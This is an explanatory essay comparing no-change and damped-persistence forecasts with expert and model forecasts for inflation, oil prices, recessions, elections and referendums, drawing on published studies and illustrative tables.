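People don't trade the inflation rate the way they trade dollars, so there is less reason to expect it to follow a random walk. For decades economists forecast inflation with the Phillips curve, a relationship in which low unemployment raises inflation and high unemployment lowers it. Atkeson and Ohanian (2001), in *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, compared such models with the rule that US inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year.

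"Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?" (Atkeson and Ohanian, 2001) compared inflation forecasts from about 1984 to 1999 with a no-change rule, which predicts that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year. The forecasts came from a textbook model, models similar to those of Stock and Watson, and the Federal Reserve staff. None was more accurate than the no-change rule. The models were also no better than a coin toss at predicting whether inflation would rise or fall.

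Stock and Watson replied in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?* (2007) that the result depended on the period. In the 1970s and early 1980s, Phillips-curve models had improved on simple forecasts. After 1984 inflation became much steadier. The errors of all methods shrank, but the models lost their advantage because there was less variation left for them to explain.

Stock and Watson described inflation as a slowly changing trend plus temporary disturbances. In the 1970s the trend moved a lot, so a high reading was a good guide to the following year's inflation. Later the trend barely moved and most changes were temporary, so an average of past inflation became more useful than the latest figure. In *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts* (2008), they concluded that Phillips curve models forecast well only in some periods, and found tentative signs that unemployment improves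 forecasts most when it is far from its normal level.

A simple replay without a Phillips curve shows the same shift. It forecasts the annual rise in the US consumer price index in two ways, by repeating the previous year's figure and by averaging the figures for the previous ten years. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points.

| Years forecast | No change | Ten-year average |
|---|---|---|
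| 1970–83 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 1984–99 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 2000–19 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The no-change forecast had its largest advantage in 1984–99, nearly the same period that Atkeson and Ohanian studied. Inflation had fallen sharply, but the ten-year average still included the high rates of the 1970s and early 1980s. By 2000 the average no longer included those years, inflation was fluctuating around 2 to 3%, and the average became the better forecast. It is still better, by 0.7 to 0.8, if we exclude 2009 and 2010, when the financial crisis briefly pushed inflation below zero.

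A forecaster in 1999 who looked at the previous 16 years would have had strong evidence for assuming no change, but that was the less accurate rule over the next 20. It could become more accurate again if inflation were no longer anchored, as many people feared during the surge of 2021 to 2023.

### Oil prices by horizon

Oil futures are contracts that fix today the price of oil to be delivered later. Central banks have often used futures prices as forecasts, but Alquist and Kilian (2010), in *What Do We Learn from the Price of Crude Oil Futures?*, found that they tended to have a higher mean squared error than a forecast of no change. A futures price can differ from the expected price because buyers and sellers want compensation for risk, and because people will pay extra to have oil in storage. Chinn and Coibion (2014), in *The Predictive Content of Commodity Futures*, were more favorable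 to futures. They found that energy futures predicted prices better than metal futures did, but that commodity futures had become less predictive since the early 2000s.

Economic models looked more successful at short horizons. In *Real-Time Forecasts of the Real Price of Oil*, Baumeister and Kilian (2012) tested models of global oil production, stocks and demand on past data, using only what was available at each date. The best results had a squared error 25% lower than a no-change forecast at one month and 24% lower at three months. Some models remained more accurate than the no-change forecast for up to a year.

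These forecasts were for monthly averages, however. If daily oil prices follow a random walk, repeating the last daily price of the month instead of the monthly average cuts the squared error by 46% at one month and, in the Reserve Bank paper's simulations, by about 12% at three. Against this tougher benchmark, the 25% gain at one month would become a loss, but part of the gain at three months would remain. Information about oil stocks and demand may therefore help most after the first month or two, when the latest price is less informative.

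Over several years, the accuracy of a no-change forecast depends mainly on whether the price tends to return to a particular level. The next table compares two ways of forecasting the annual average price of Brent crude, repeating the latest year's price and using the average of the latest ten years. It shows mean absolute errors in dollars per barrel.

| Years ahead | 2005–14: no change | 2005–14: ten-year average | 2015–24: no change | 2015–24: ten-year average |
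|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 38 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 | 26 | 49 | 31 | 21 |
| 5 | 37 | 57 | 34 | 15 |

One year ahead, forecasting no change in the oil price was more accurate than using an average of earlier prices in both decades. At three and five years, it was clearly better in the first decade and clearly worse in the second. Between 2005 and 2014, the price rose to a much higher level as demand grew, especially in China, so an average of earlier prices was far too low. In the following decade, the price swung widely but kept returning to between $40 and $100. The five-year forecast periods overlap so much that each decade amounts to about two independent tests.

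### How much an anchor helps

Tests on past data support the no-change forecast most strongly for freely traded prices, at horizons of up to about a year. For major currencies, the result has held through forty years of attempts to overturn it, because traders act on any predictable change before it happens. The right baseline is the latest daily price, and beating only last month's average doesn't show that a model can forecast.

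The evidence for no-change forecasts is weaker at longer horizons and for series that tend to return to a stable level because of, for example, a central bank's inflation target or the cost of goods abroad. Damped persistence is often a sensible compromise in these cases, but it requires an estimate of the level to which the series will return. Brent oil averaged $23 over the ten years to the end of 2004, $86 over the next ten and $66 over the ten after that. The previous ten-year average was therefore a nearly useless estimate at the end of 2004 but a fairly good one at the end of 2014, and the difference would have been hard to predict from past prices alone.

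## Economic forecasts issued before recessions and inflation surges

Forecasts that institutions published before a recession or inflation surge avoid the hindsight that can favor a model tested later on past data. They also include judgement that the model would lack, such as an allowance for a tax rise the government has just announced.

These records have weaknesses too. They contain few independent shocks, because a global crisis hits dozens of countries at once. Statisticians also keep revising the outcomes. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) scores growth forecasts against estimates made three years later where possible, and its recent growth forecasts look worse on that basis than against the first official figures. A government can also react to a pessimistic forecast and prevent it from coming true.

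### Recessions

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) studies growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. The forecasts come from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and from Consensus Forecasts, a monthly survey that averages private forecasters' predictions. The paper counts any calendar year in which a country's output fell as a recession, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases. The table shows the results for the private forecasters.

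| Date of forecast | Recessions predicted | False alarms | Correct yes/no forecasts | Average overestimate of growth in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 88.1% | 5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 88.0% | 4.8 points |
| April of the recession year | 84 | 27 | 92.6% | 2.0 points |
| October of the recession year | 118 | 33 | 94.8% | 0.4 points |

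Always predicting no recession would have been right 88.3% of the time, slightly more often than professional forecasts made before the year began. A few of the recessions were tiny, such as Israel's 0.1% contraction in 2002, but most forecasts that missed a recession were far off. In the April before a recession, the average forecast was for growth of about 3%.

The IMF's record was almost the same. It predicted 6 recessions in the first April and 81 in the second. It did worse across a wider set of countries. According to BNN Bloomberg (2019), the economist Brigden counted the IMF's recession forecasts since 1988 and found that it had predicted fewer than a quarter of downturns by the spring of the year they occurred.

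A no-change forecast of growth repeats the last known year's figure, so it misses the first year of every recession and predicts another recession year after each one. In An and colleagues' list, 47 of the 153 recession years directly followed another in the same country. A no-change forecast would have caught those 47 and raised about 100 false alarms. Professional forecasters did clearly better. By April of the recession year, when the previous year's figure was roughly known, they had caught 84 with 27 false alarms.

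For forecasts made a year earlier, the latest full-year figure was for two years before the target year. Repeating that figure would have correctly predicted 21 recessions, four times as many as the professionals did, but it would also have raised well over 100 false alarms, compared with their eight. The professionals' advantage at that horizon came from predicting the end of recessions rather than their start.

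Of the 153 recessions in the sample, 40 occurred in 2009, so they provide much less evidence than 153 unrelated recessions would. The five correct predictions made furthest in advance were all for recessions in 2008 or later. Private forecasters had predicted none of the 70 recessions before 2008 by April of the previous year, and only one by that October.

An and colleagues consider three explanations for the late warnings. Forecasters may lack information, fear for their reputations if they wrongly predict a recession, or be slow to accept bad news. Forecasters missed strong booms too, and even in December of a boom year their forecasts were about 1.5 points too low. This suggests a lack of information, because fear of wrongly predicting a recession wouldn't stop anyone from predicting a boom. Forecasters also seem to adjust slowly. For each point that private forecasters revised a forecast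 between October and April, they typically revised it another 0.35 points in the same direction by the next October, but this pattern was not statistically significant in recession years.

False alarms were rare in that sample, but the Bank of England raised a prominent one in August and November 2022, when it forecast a prolonged fall in UK output that didn't happen. Energy prices fell faster than the Bank had assumed, and the government subsidized household bills.

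### The inflation surge

UK inflation rose from under 1% in early 2021 to almost 11% in late 2022, then fell to about 4% by the end of 2023. The table compares some of the Bank of England's published forecasts with a no-change forecast, which repeats the inflation rate from the last full quarter before publication. All figures are annual inflation rates in percent.

| Published | Quarter forecast | Horizon | Bank of England | No change | Outcome |
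|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | April–June 2022 | One quarter | 7.0 | 4.9 | 9.2 |
| November 2021 | October–December 2022 | One year | 3.4 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| August 2022 | October–December 2022 | One quarter | 13.1 | 9.2 | 10.8 |
| August 2022 | July–September 2023 | One year | 9.5 | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| August 2023 | October–December 2023 | One quarter | about 5 | 8.4 | 4.2 |
| November 2022 | October–December 2023 | One year | 5.2 | 10.0 | 4.2 |

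Both forecasts were far too low while inflation was rising, though the Bank's was somewhat closer. The no-change forecast would have been slightly closer had it repeated the latest month's inflation rate instead of the latest quarter's, since inflation was already 5.4% in December 2021.

The Bank did much better while inflation was falling. Annual inflation compares today's prices with those of a year ago, so a large price rise drops out of the comparison after 12 months. Household energy bills had jumped in April and October 2022, so forecasters could see well in advance that annual inflation was likely to fall in April and October 2023 unless bills jumped again. A no-change forecast of annual inflation doesn't take these likely falls into account.

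The no-change forecast beat both of the Bank's forecasts from August 2022. The Bank had assumed that wholesale energy prices, then at record levels, would stay high, which was close to a no-change forecast. In September the government announced a cap on household energy bills, and in November the Bank switched to assuming the lower prices implied by futures markets. Wholesale prices then fell faster than futures prices had implied.

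The European Central Bank (ECB) also missed the rise, as Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?* points out. In December 2021 the ECB forecast average eurozone inflation of 3.2% for 2022, but the outcome was 8.4%. Repeating the latest monthly rate, 4.9%, would have been closer. A year later the ECB forecast 6.3% for 2023, and the outcome was 5.4%. Repeating the latest monthly rate, about 10%, would have been much less accurate this time because inflation was falling.

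### Forecasting a return to 2%

The Bank's inflation target is 2%, and its forecasts for two or three years ahead are usually close to that. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) compares the Bank's forecasts with no-change forecasts over two five-year periods. The table gives the mean absolute errors in percentage points and adds a third rule that always forecasts 2%, tested against the official inflation figures.

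| Forecast | 2014–18: one quarter | One year | Three years | 2019–23: one quarter | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| No change | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Always 2% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

For the next quarter, the Bank's error was about half that of the no-change forecast in the first period and just over a third in the second. Three years ahead, the Bank's advantage over no change shrank from 61% to 14%, and its forecasts were no more accurate than a constant forecast of 2%. Each period has only 20 quarters, and the errors overlap. Coroneo found that the Bank's advantage over no change in 2019–23 was statistically significant at every horizon when measured by absolute error, but not consistently under other ways of weighting the errors.

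A forecast that inflation will fall from 10% to 2% assumes that the economy still works as it did in previous decades, when inflation stayed near 2%. Although the forecast predicts change, it is a form of damped persistence, which goes wrong when the average has shifted.

This assumption was reasonable because a central bank can raise interest rates until inflation falls. UK inflation did return to 2% in May 2024, but in August 2021 the Bank had forecast a peak of 4.0% at the end of that year and a return to about 2% by the end of 2023. When inflation peaked, it was 8.2 points above that forecast.

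Central bankers reply that their forecasts are conditional. The Bank takes its assumptions about future energy prices and interest rates from financial markets, and in the 2026 speech *Central reservations*, Taylor calls such forecasts "what-if" exercises. This defence works well for the peak in inflation. When the Bank's staff re-ran the August 2021 forecast with actual energy prices, about half of the 8.2-point error disappeared. They attribute most of the rest, three points, to global export prices, although two of those points depend on a later estimate that these prices affected the UK more than usual.

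The defence is less convincing for the period after the peak. Inflation averaged nearly two percentage points above the two-year-ahead forecasts made since mid-2021, and wrong assumptions about energy and interest rates explain little of the gap. In August 2021, markets expected interest rates to rise by 0.45 points. They rose by 5.15 points, which should have made inflation lower than forecast. Bank of England staff think that high inflation fed into wages, and that firms and workers may have made longer-lasting changes to how they set prices and pay.

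### Shifting the forecast by the latest error

After a large miss, a forecaster can add the latest error to the next forecast, which economists call an intercept correction. *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2026) notes that forecasters have used such corrections for decades and that critics derided them as "con adjustments". The paper also shows why a simple correction is too small when the trend has changed.

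In one example, prices follow a steady trend and then start to rise faster, with most of the extra growth coming at first. If the first forecast after the break is 1 point too low, a forecast based on the old trend will be about 1.6 points too low in the next period. Adding the first error to that forecast leaves it 0.6 points too low. Treating the first error as the start of a new trend and extending it brings the expected error close to zero.

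In *Forecasting UK Inflation over 2021–2024* (2025), the same economists tested this on monthly UK consumer prices, including housing costs. They began with a trend fitted to data up to March 2021. When a forecast missed badly, they added a correction. When the next forecast missed in the same direction, they looked for a new trend that made the corrections unnecessary.

| First large miss | Period forecast with the new trend | Typical error in the price level |
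|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 5 months, to September 2021 | 0.15% |
| October 2021 | 5 months, to March 2022 | 0.40% |
| April 2022 | 17 months, to September 2023 | 0.47% |

A fourth break came in October 2023, when price rises slowed. Castle and colleagues count seven large errors in all, but no long run of them. The 17-month forecast is the most impressive because it followed inflation past its peak and into its decline. Inflation fell partly because the earlier price jumps dropped out of the annual comparison.

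The economists obtained these results by applying their method to past data, and they already knew about the surge when they developed it. They also chose the shape of each new trend after seeing the second forecast miss, but the scored periods include the month of that miss. In a related article, *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, they attribute the Bank's failure partly to slow reactions and partly to unpredictable shocks.

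The correction can also make forecasts worse when nothing has changed, because it extends a one-off error as a trend. In the economists' simulations, a test at the 1% level flagged an ordinary observation about 1% of the time, so someone who ran it every month would have an 11% chance of at least one false signal a year. Waiting for a second large error in the same direction makes a false signal very unlikely, but it means another month of bad forecasts if something has changed.

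### Shorter windows and averages

Another remedy is to use only recent data, so that figures from before the shift soon drop out. A simple test applies four rules to the official UK inflation figures, with the same dates and scoring as Coroneo's comparison. The table shows each rule's mean absolute error in percentage points.

| Forecast | One quarter, 2014–18 | One quarter, 2019–23 | One year, 2014–18 | One year, 2019–23 |
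|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest quarter (no change) | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Average of the last four quarters | 0.9 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Average of the last five years | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Halfway between the latest quarter and 2% | 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

The shortest of the three windows gave the most accurate forecasts for the next quarter in both periods. For forecasts a year ahead, the length of the window hardly mattered during the surge, because the five-year average missed the rise and the short windows adjusted to it but then missed the fall. A short window helps most when the new level lasts much longer than the forecast horizon, and the surge didn't last that long.

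The average of the no-change forecast and a constant forecast of 2% was slightly less accurate than the no-change forecast alone one quarter ahead, but about 0.3 points more accurate one year ahead in both the calmer and the more volatile years.

Averaging many forecasters brought little benefit, because they tended to miss the same shocks. Over 2015–25, the average of outside forecasts for inflation one year ahead had a typical error about 10% larger than the Bank of England's. *The empirical performance of ECB/Eurosystem staff inflation projections since 2000* (Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues, 2024) found that the private consensus and the ECB's staff were equally accurate in forecasting eurozone inflation one year ahead.

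Chahad and colleagues also tested forecasts derived from inflation-linked financial contracts. Their one-quarter-ahead errors were 14% larger than the staff's up to 2019, but 12% smaller over the whole period to early 2024. Markets may have reacted to the surge faster than the staff did, although the differences were not statistically significant.

### Foreseeing a shift and recovering from it

None of these corrections can predict a shift. Castle, quoted in INET Oxford's *Bank of England mis-forecasts spur development of new methods*, describes the group's forecasts as very accurate "other than immediately after each unmodelled shift", a period that includes the months when a warning would have been most useful.

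Some shifts are announced in advance. In early February 2022 the UK energy regulator announced that typical household bills would rise by 54% in April. A method based only on past prices could not use this information, and the trend forecast for April was badly wrong. The Bank's February forecast allowed for a large rise in bills, which is one reason it was 2.1 points closer to the outcome than the no-change forecast. Russia's invasion of Ukraine three weeks later pushed prices up further.

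Recovery depends mainly on the size of the shift relative to normal noise. In Castle and colleagues' simulations, one observation was enough to detect a change in the growth rate more than 90% of the time if the change was at least four times the typical random error. A change half as large took two observations. With monthly prices, that means a delay of one or two months, but annual growth figures arrive too slowly for the method to give timely warning of a recession.

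The Bank's accuracy has not returned to its pre-pandemic level. The root-mean-square error of its one-year-ahead inflation forecasts rose from 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 to 3.7 in 2022–25. Its 2026 evaluation compared the Bank's forecasts with three kinds of model and the average of outside forecasters, but not with a no-change forecast. None of these alternatives would have done better overall. The ECB's accuracy, by contrast, had begun to improve by late 2022, according to Chahad and colleagues.

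The Bank of England's February 2026 *Monetary Policy Report* again forecast that inflation would soon return to about 2%, this time from April. By the end of April, the Bank was warning that it might have to raise interest rates if the war in Iran continued (Peel Hunt, *Bank of England scenarios from the April Monetary Policy Report*, 2026).

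## Elections and referendums

Election forecasts are easier to score than economic ones because officials publish the result within weeks and rarely revise it by much. But elections are infrequent. The United States held only 20 presidential elections from 1948 to 2024, few enough for a bad forecasting rule to look good by luck.

Before an election, "nothing will change" can mean that the last result will repeat, that the incumbent will win, that today's polls will hold, or that the vote will split evenly, as it roughly does in a closely divided country. The table applies all four forecasts to two US presidential elections. The percentages are the Democratic share of votes cast for the two major parties.

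| Forecast | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Last result repeats | 51.1% | 52.3% |
| Incumbent wins | Trump | Harris, as the governing party's candidate |
| Polls hold | 53.8% | 51.5% |
| Even split | 50% | 50% |
| Actual result | 52.3% (Biden won) | 49.2% (Trump won) |

The 2020 poll figure comes from RealClearPolitics' final average, as reported in Panagopoulos (2021). The 2024 figure is the polling average from a month before the vote, as reported in Graefe's *The PollyVote Forecast for the 2024 US Presidential Election*.

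In 2020 the forecasts conflicted. A forecaster who assumed the incumbent would win predicted a Trump victory, while one who relied on the polls expected Biden to win easily. Assuming the last result would repeat gave no clear forecast, because in 2016 Clinton had won more votes than Trump but lost the Electoral College, the state-by-state count that decides the presidency. In 2024 all three methods favored Harris, who lost.

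Whether "the incumbent party will win" is a good forecast depends on how long the party has been in office. From 1948 to 2024, parties that had held the White House for one term kept it in seven of ten elections, while those that had held it for two or more terms kept it in two of ten. Mongrain and Stegmaier's *Introduction to Forecasting the 2024 US Elections* describes this disadvantage of long incumbency as one of the main lessons of the forecasting literature.

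### The 2024 US presidential election

PollyVote, a project that has combined election forecasts since 2004, added two naive models in 2020. One is the even split. The other is an equation by the political scientist Helmut Norpoth, which PollyVote's *Naive forecast* gives as

V = 50.4 + 0.46 × (last Democratic share) − 0.49 × (the share before that).

The equation's forecast rises with a party's vote share in the last election and falls with its share in the one before, so it predicts that a party's success will wear off. Biden won 51.3% of all votes in 2020 to Trump's 46.8%, a two-party share of 52.3%. In 2016 Clinton won 48.2% to Trump's 46.1%, a two-party share of 51.1%. The forecast for Harris in 2024 is therefore 50.4 + 24.06 − 25.04, or 49.4%. She won 48.3% of all votes to Trump's 49.8%, a two-party share of 49.2%.

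| Forecast | Harris's two-party share | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Electoral-cycle equation | 49.4% | 0.2 |
| Even split | 50% | 0.8 |
| Typical national poll in the last two weeks | varied | 1.3 |
| Typical academic forecast | 47.2–54.5% | 2.0 |
| Poll average a month before | 51.5% | 2.3 |
| Last result | 52.3% | 3.1 |

The figure for the final polls comes from the *Task Force on 2024 Pre Election Polling Report Executive Summary* (2025) by AAPOR, the US association of opinion researchers, which found an average error of 2.6 points on the margin between the candidates. If one voter in a hundred switches sides, the margin moves by two points but each candidate's share moves by only one, so the equivalent error in Harris's share is 1.3 points.

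The academic forecasts are the nine in Mongrain and Stegmaier's list, excluding PollyVote's own, that gave a popular-vote figure for Harris. They include regression models, a betting market and a poll. Only two were more accurate than predicting an even split. The average of all nine, 50.4%, missed by 1.2 points, less than the typical forecast did, because forecasts that were too high partly offset those that were too low.

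Applying the same three naive rules to the five previous elections shows that one election proves little. The table gives the rules' errors in percentage points.

| Election | Last result | Even split | Electoral-cycle equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 2008 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| 2012 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 2016 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 2020 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
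| Average | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

The equation that came first in 2024 had the largest average error, even though Norpoth estimated it from elections going back to 1828, probably including several of those compared here. The even split had the smallest average error, but PollyVote adopted it after a run of close elections. An even split would have missed by nine points in 1984, when Walter Mondale won 41% of the two-party vote.

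The ranking can also change if we score forecasts on whether they name the winner instead of on their error in vote share. *Evolving approaches to election forecasting* (Evans, 2015) gives the example of a candidate who wins with 51%. A forecast of 49% is closer to that result than a forecast of 56%, but it names the wrong winner. AAPOR found that state polls in 2024 were more accurate than in any presidential election since 1944. But Silver Bulletin's *So, how did the polls do in 2024?* found that polls of the presidential race named the right winner only 63% of the time, their worst rate since 1998. Many of the races were so close that a small error put the wrong candidate ahead.

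### How far ahead polls can be trusted

Pollsters usually ask how people would vote if the election were today, so using a poll as a forecast assumes that opinion won't change. Jennings and Wlezien, in *Election Polling Errors across Time and Space*, tested this assumption on 30,916 national polls from 351 elections in 45 countries between 1942 and 2017. They averaged each day's polls and compared each party's average share with its eventual vote share.

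| Time before the election | Average error in a party's share |
|---|---|
| 150–200 days | about 4 points |
| 50 days | about 3 points |
| The day before | under 2 points |

The average polling error 200 days before election day was 5.9 points in presidential elections but only 3.3 in legislative ones. Voters' attachment to parties tends to last, whereas many voters know little about a presidential candidate that early. Polls become more accurate closer to election day partly because there are more of them to average.

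Polls are imperfect even in the final week before an election, because some of their error has nothing to do with changing opinion. In the 16 countries for which Jennings and Wlezien knew the sample sizes, the average error that week was 1.8 points, while chance in choosing respondents should have produced only 0.7. Polls have not become less accurate over time, with an average final-week error of 2.1 points in the 1940s and 1950s and 2.0 from 2000 onwards.

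Early polls are more useful if the forecaster adjusts them toward each party's normal share of the vote, a form of damped persistence. Jennings, Lewis-Beck and Wlezien, in *Election Forecasting*, compared raw polls with a regression that estimates how much of a party's early poll standing usually carries through to the vote. If half carries through, a candidate polling ten points above the party's normal share should finish five points above it.

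For US presidential elections from 1952 to 2012, researchers looked for the earliest day from which each method was never significantly less accurate than on the last day, or never less accurate by more than a set margin.

| Extra error allowed | Raw polls | Polls adjusted by regression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 days before | 48 days before |
| 0.5 points | 14 days | 86 days |
| 1 point | 19 days | over 200 days |
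| 2 points | 89 days | over 200 days |

The comparison somewhat favors the regression because Jennings and colleagues fitted it to the same elections they used to score it. They also measured the errors differently, using average absolute errors for the raw polls and root-mean-square errors for the regression. With only 16 elections, the test could also miss real differences in accuracy. Still, the gap is large, which suggests that an early lead contains useful information even though it is a poor forecast of the final margin.

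In October 2013, 559 days before Britain's 2015 election, the Oxford political scientist Stephen Fisher had a poll average of 33% for the governing Conservatives and 38% for Labour. Past elections suggested that the polls were biased towards Labour and that parties tended to return towards their usual support. Fisher (2017) recalls in *Election Forecasting* that adjusting for both put the Conservatives at 40% and Labour at 32%. The final polls had the parties level at 34%, but the result was 38% to 31%.

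Fisher's early forecast was partly lucky, since its 95% range for the Conservatives ran from 28% to 52%. As the election approached, the method gave more weight to current polls and became less accurate. The last version gave the Conservatives only a 3.3% chance of winning the 331 seats they won.

### Why polls move when results are predictable

In 1988 the Democrat Michael Dukakis at one point led George H. W. Bush by 17 points in the polls, but he lost the election by 8. In *Party Competition and Media Messages in U.S. Presidential Elections*, Gelman and King use this case to introduce a paradox. Polls swing widely during a campaign, yet political scientists can often predict the result to within a few points using information available months before the vote.

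Washington Monthly's *A non random walk down campaign street* (2012) quotes the forecaster Nate Silver as saying that a random walk is usually the most robust assumption for races with many polls. Under that assumption, today's lead is the best forecast. The article argues that polls differ from share prices because the economy and other background conditions often indicate where the polls will end up. Survey respondents, unlike traders, have no reason to act early on a change they expect.

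Gelman and King (1993), in *Why Are American Presidential Election Campaign Polls so Variable*, sought to explain the variability by what voters know. In Johnston and Lachance's summary of the argument, voters early in a campaign answer pollsters using whatever information is at hand, which may be incomplete or wrong. The campaign then teaches them how the candidates relate to their own party loyalties, their ideology and the economy, and their answers move towards the vote that these lasting influences would have predicted. On this account, the puzzle is where the polls start, since the direction of their later movement is largely predictable.

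Some of the movement in polls may come from changes in who responds. Graefe cites work suggesting that party conventions and debates alter people's willingness to answer a poll more than their choice of candidate. If a good debate makes a candidate's supporters enthusiastic and more of them respond, the candidate's lead in the polls grows even if nobody has switched sides.

Gelman and King's argument is weakest in its use of the word "predictable", because a forecast within a few points often can't pick the winner of a close race. *Predicting elections* (Graefe, 2018) examined the four US presidential elections from 2004 to 2016. Models based only on background conditions missed the two-party share by 3.2 points on average, compared with 1.5 for the polls on the same dates and 1.6 for political scientists' own forecasts. Predicting an even split every time would have missed by 1.8 points,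 with the elections weighted in the same way.

The models were still useful when combined with polls and expert forecasts. In 2004 and 2016 they erred in the opposite direction from the other two, so some of the errors cancelled out. Averaging all three cut the error to 1.2 points.

### Districts and the uniform swing

Districts tend to keep their political lean relative to the country even when the national result changes. A district that was ten points more conservative than the country at the last election will probably be about ten points more conservative at the next one. Forecasters therefore add the national change in each party's vote share to its last share in every district, a method called uniform swing.

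The method gives the correct winner in all 50 states in 2024. Biden had won the national vote by 4.5 points in 2020 and Harris lost it by 1.5, so the method subtracts six points from Biden's margin in each state. The resulting margins are less accurate than the winners. The method gives Trump a lead of about 9 points in Florida, where he won by 13, and about 5 in Wisconsin, where he won by less than 1. This test also uses the actual national swing, which a forecaster would have had to predict.

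Before the 2024 election, some pollsters asked people how they had voted in 2020 and adjusted the sample to match the 2020 result. This helps if the main problem is that the sample has too few supporters of one party. Split Ticket's *2024 Showed The Value Of Polling* (2024) argues that these polls generally missed how far the map had changed. A New York Times poll did show a large change in Florida, with Trump ahead by 13 points in a state he had won by only 3 in 2020.

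Fisher found that most of the error in seat forecasts for Britain's 2015 election came from the national polls. Applying a uniform swing based on the actual change in votes across England and Wales gives the Conservatives 320 seats there and Labour 240. The parties won 330 and 231. Many seats departed from the uniform pattern, but the departures largely cancelled out, with eight Conservative gains from Labour offsetting eight Labour gains from the Conservatives.

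Scottish voters had realigned by the 2015 general election, held the year after Scotland's independence referendum. The Scottish National Party (SNP) won 50% of the Scottish vote, up from 20% in 2010. Because the SNP stood only in Scotland, its share of the UK vote rose by just three points. Labour's UK share also rose, by about 1.5 points. A forecaster who applied those UK-wide changes to every Scottish seat would have predicted that Labour would keep all 41 seats it had won there in 2010, but it kept only one.

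Applying uniform swing to Scotland separately removes most of the error. Fisher calculates that this gives the SNP 55 seats, one fewer than it won. To make this correction before the election, a forecaster needed Scottish polls and had to notice that Scotland was no longer swinging with the rest of Britain.

Uniform swing also produces impossible results when a party collapses. The Liberal Democrats' national share fell by 15 points in 2015, so the method gives them a negative vote share in every seat where they had started with less than 15%.

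### Referendums and the return to the status quo

A referendum often has no recent result to use as a forecast. For the UK's 2016 vote on leaving the European Union, the BBC wanted to tell viewers whether an early result from Sunderland or Swindon was good for Leave or Remain. Fisher (2016), in *Why did the UK vote to leave the European Union?*, explains that he and John Curtice had to estimate each area's likely vote from more than 61,000 survey interviews.

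Status quo forecasts for referendums usually predict that voters will move back towards the existing arrangement. Fisher attributes this shift to risk aversion. As the vote approaches, some supporters of change become nervous, and undecided voters tend to choose the familiar option. Support for change should therefore fall during the campaign, and the final polls should still overstate it. Fisher expected the opposite if campaigners managed to present change as the real status quo.

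There was good evidence for the second prediction. *How accurate will the Scottish independence referendum polls be?* (Fisher, 2014), written a week before the vote in September 2014, examined 16 earlier referendums and found that the final polls had overstated the vote for change in 12. In Quebec in 1995, the final polls pointed to independence, but voters narrowly rejected it.

Polls showed large leads for staying in the UK until a month before Scotland's 2014 independence referendum, when the leads narrowed sharply (Fisher 2014). Renwick pointed out at the time that opinion seemed to be moving away from the status quo, when it usually moves towards it. The status quo still did better than the final polls suggested. They put support for independence at about 48%, excluding undecided voters, and the result was 44.7%.

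Leave won the 2016 EU referendum, although both the polls and the expected return to the status quo favoured Remain. In March, *First Forecast for the Brexit Referendum* (Fisher and Renwick, 2016) started from a poll average of 55% for Remain, added almost three points for the expected return to the status quo, and gave Remain an 87% chance of winning. By the eve of the vote, the poll average had fallen to 51%. Fisher and Renwick added 1.5 points, forecast 52% for Remain and put its chance of winning at 64%. Remain got 48.1%, so the adjustment increased the error from about three points to about four.

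Other forecasters relied on the same pattern. Kellner (2016), in *Don't celebrate too soon, Brexiters*, cited six British referendums with a late move to the status quo. On the eve of the vote, a director of the polling company YouGov said the race was too close to call but told Fortune (2016) that the recent trend was towards Remain, the status quo, as in past referendums. Fisher's comparison of forecasts from that evening shows the effect of such expectations.

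| Forecast on 22 June 2016 | Remain share | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Polls | 50.6% | 2.5 |
| Ordinary citizens' expectations | 52.0% | 3.9 |
| Models based on polls | 52.5% | 4.4 |
| Betting markets | 53.5% | 5.4 |
| Experts | 55.1% | 7.0 |
| Models not based on polls | 55.6% | 7.5 |

The result did not refute Fisher and Renwick's method, which had given Leave a 36% chance and Remain a 95% range of 42% to 62% of the vote. They had also warned that many referendums went against the average pattern. Their later survey research found that people who were unsure what Brexit would lead to were more likely to vote Remain. Risk aversion therefore probably helped Remain, but the widespread expectation that leaving would reduce immigration outweighed it.

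A larger sample gives a better idea of how useful the adjustment is. Fisher lists 22 referendums, including Brexit, in which the final polls put support for change between 45% and just over 53%. The table compares three rules on these referendums.

| Rule | Referendums called correctly | Average error in the vote for change |
|---|---|---|
| The status quo always wins | 14 of 22 | no share forecast |
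| The final polls hold | 17 of 22 | 2.7 points |
| Subtract 1.5 points from support for change | 16 of 22 | 2.5 points |

The final polls overstated support for change in 15 of the 22 cases, so the tendency is real. But the average overstatement is small compared with how much the polling error varies between referendums, and correcting for it barely improves the forecast. Even that gain may be exaggerated, because Fisher and Renwick probably estimated the 1.5 points partly from the same referendums.

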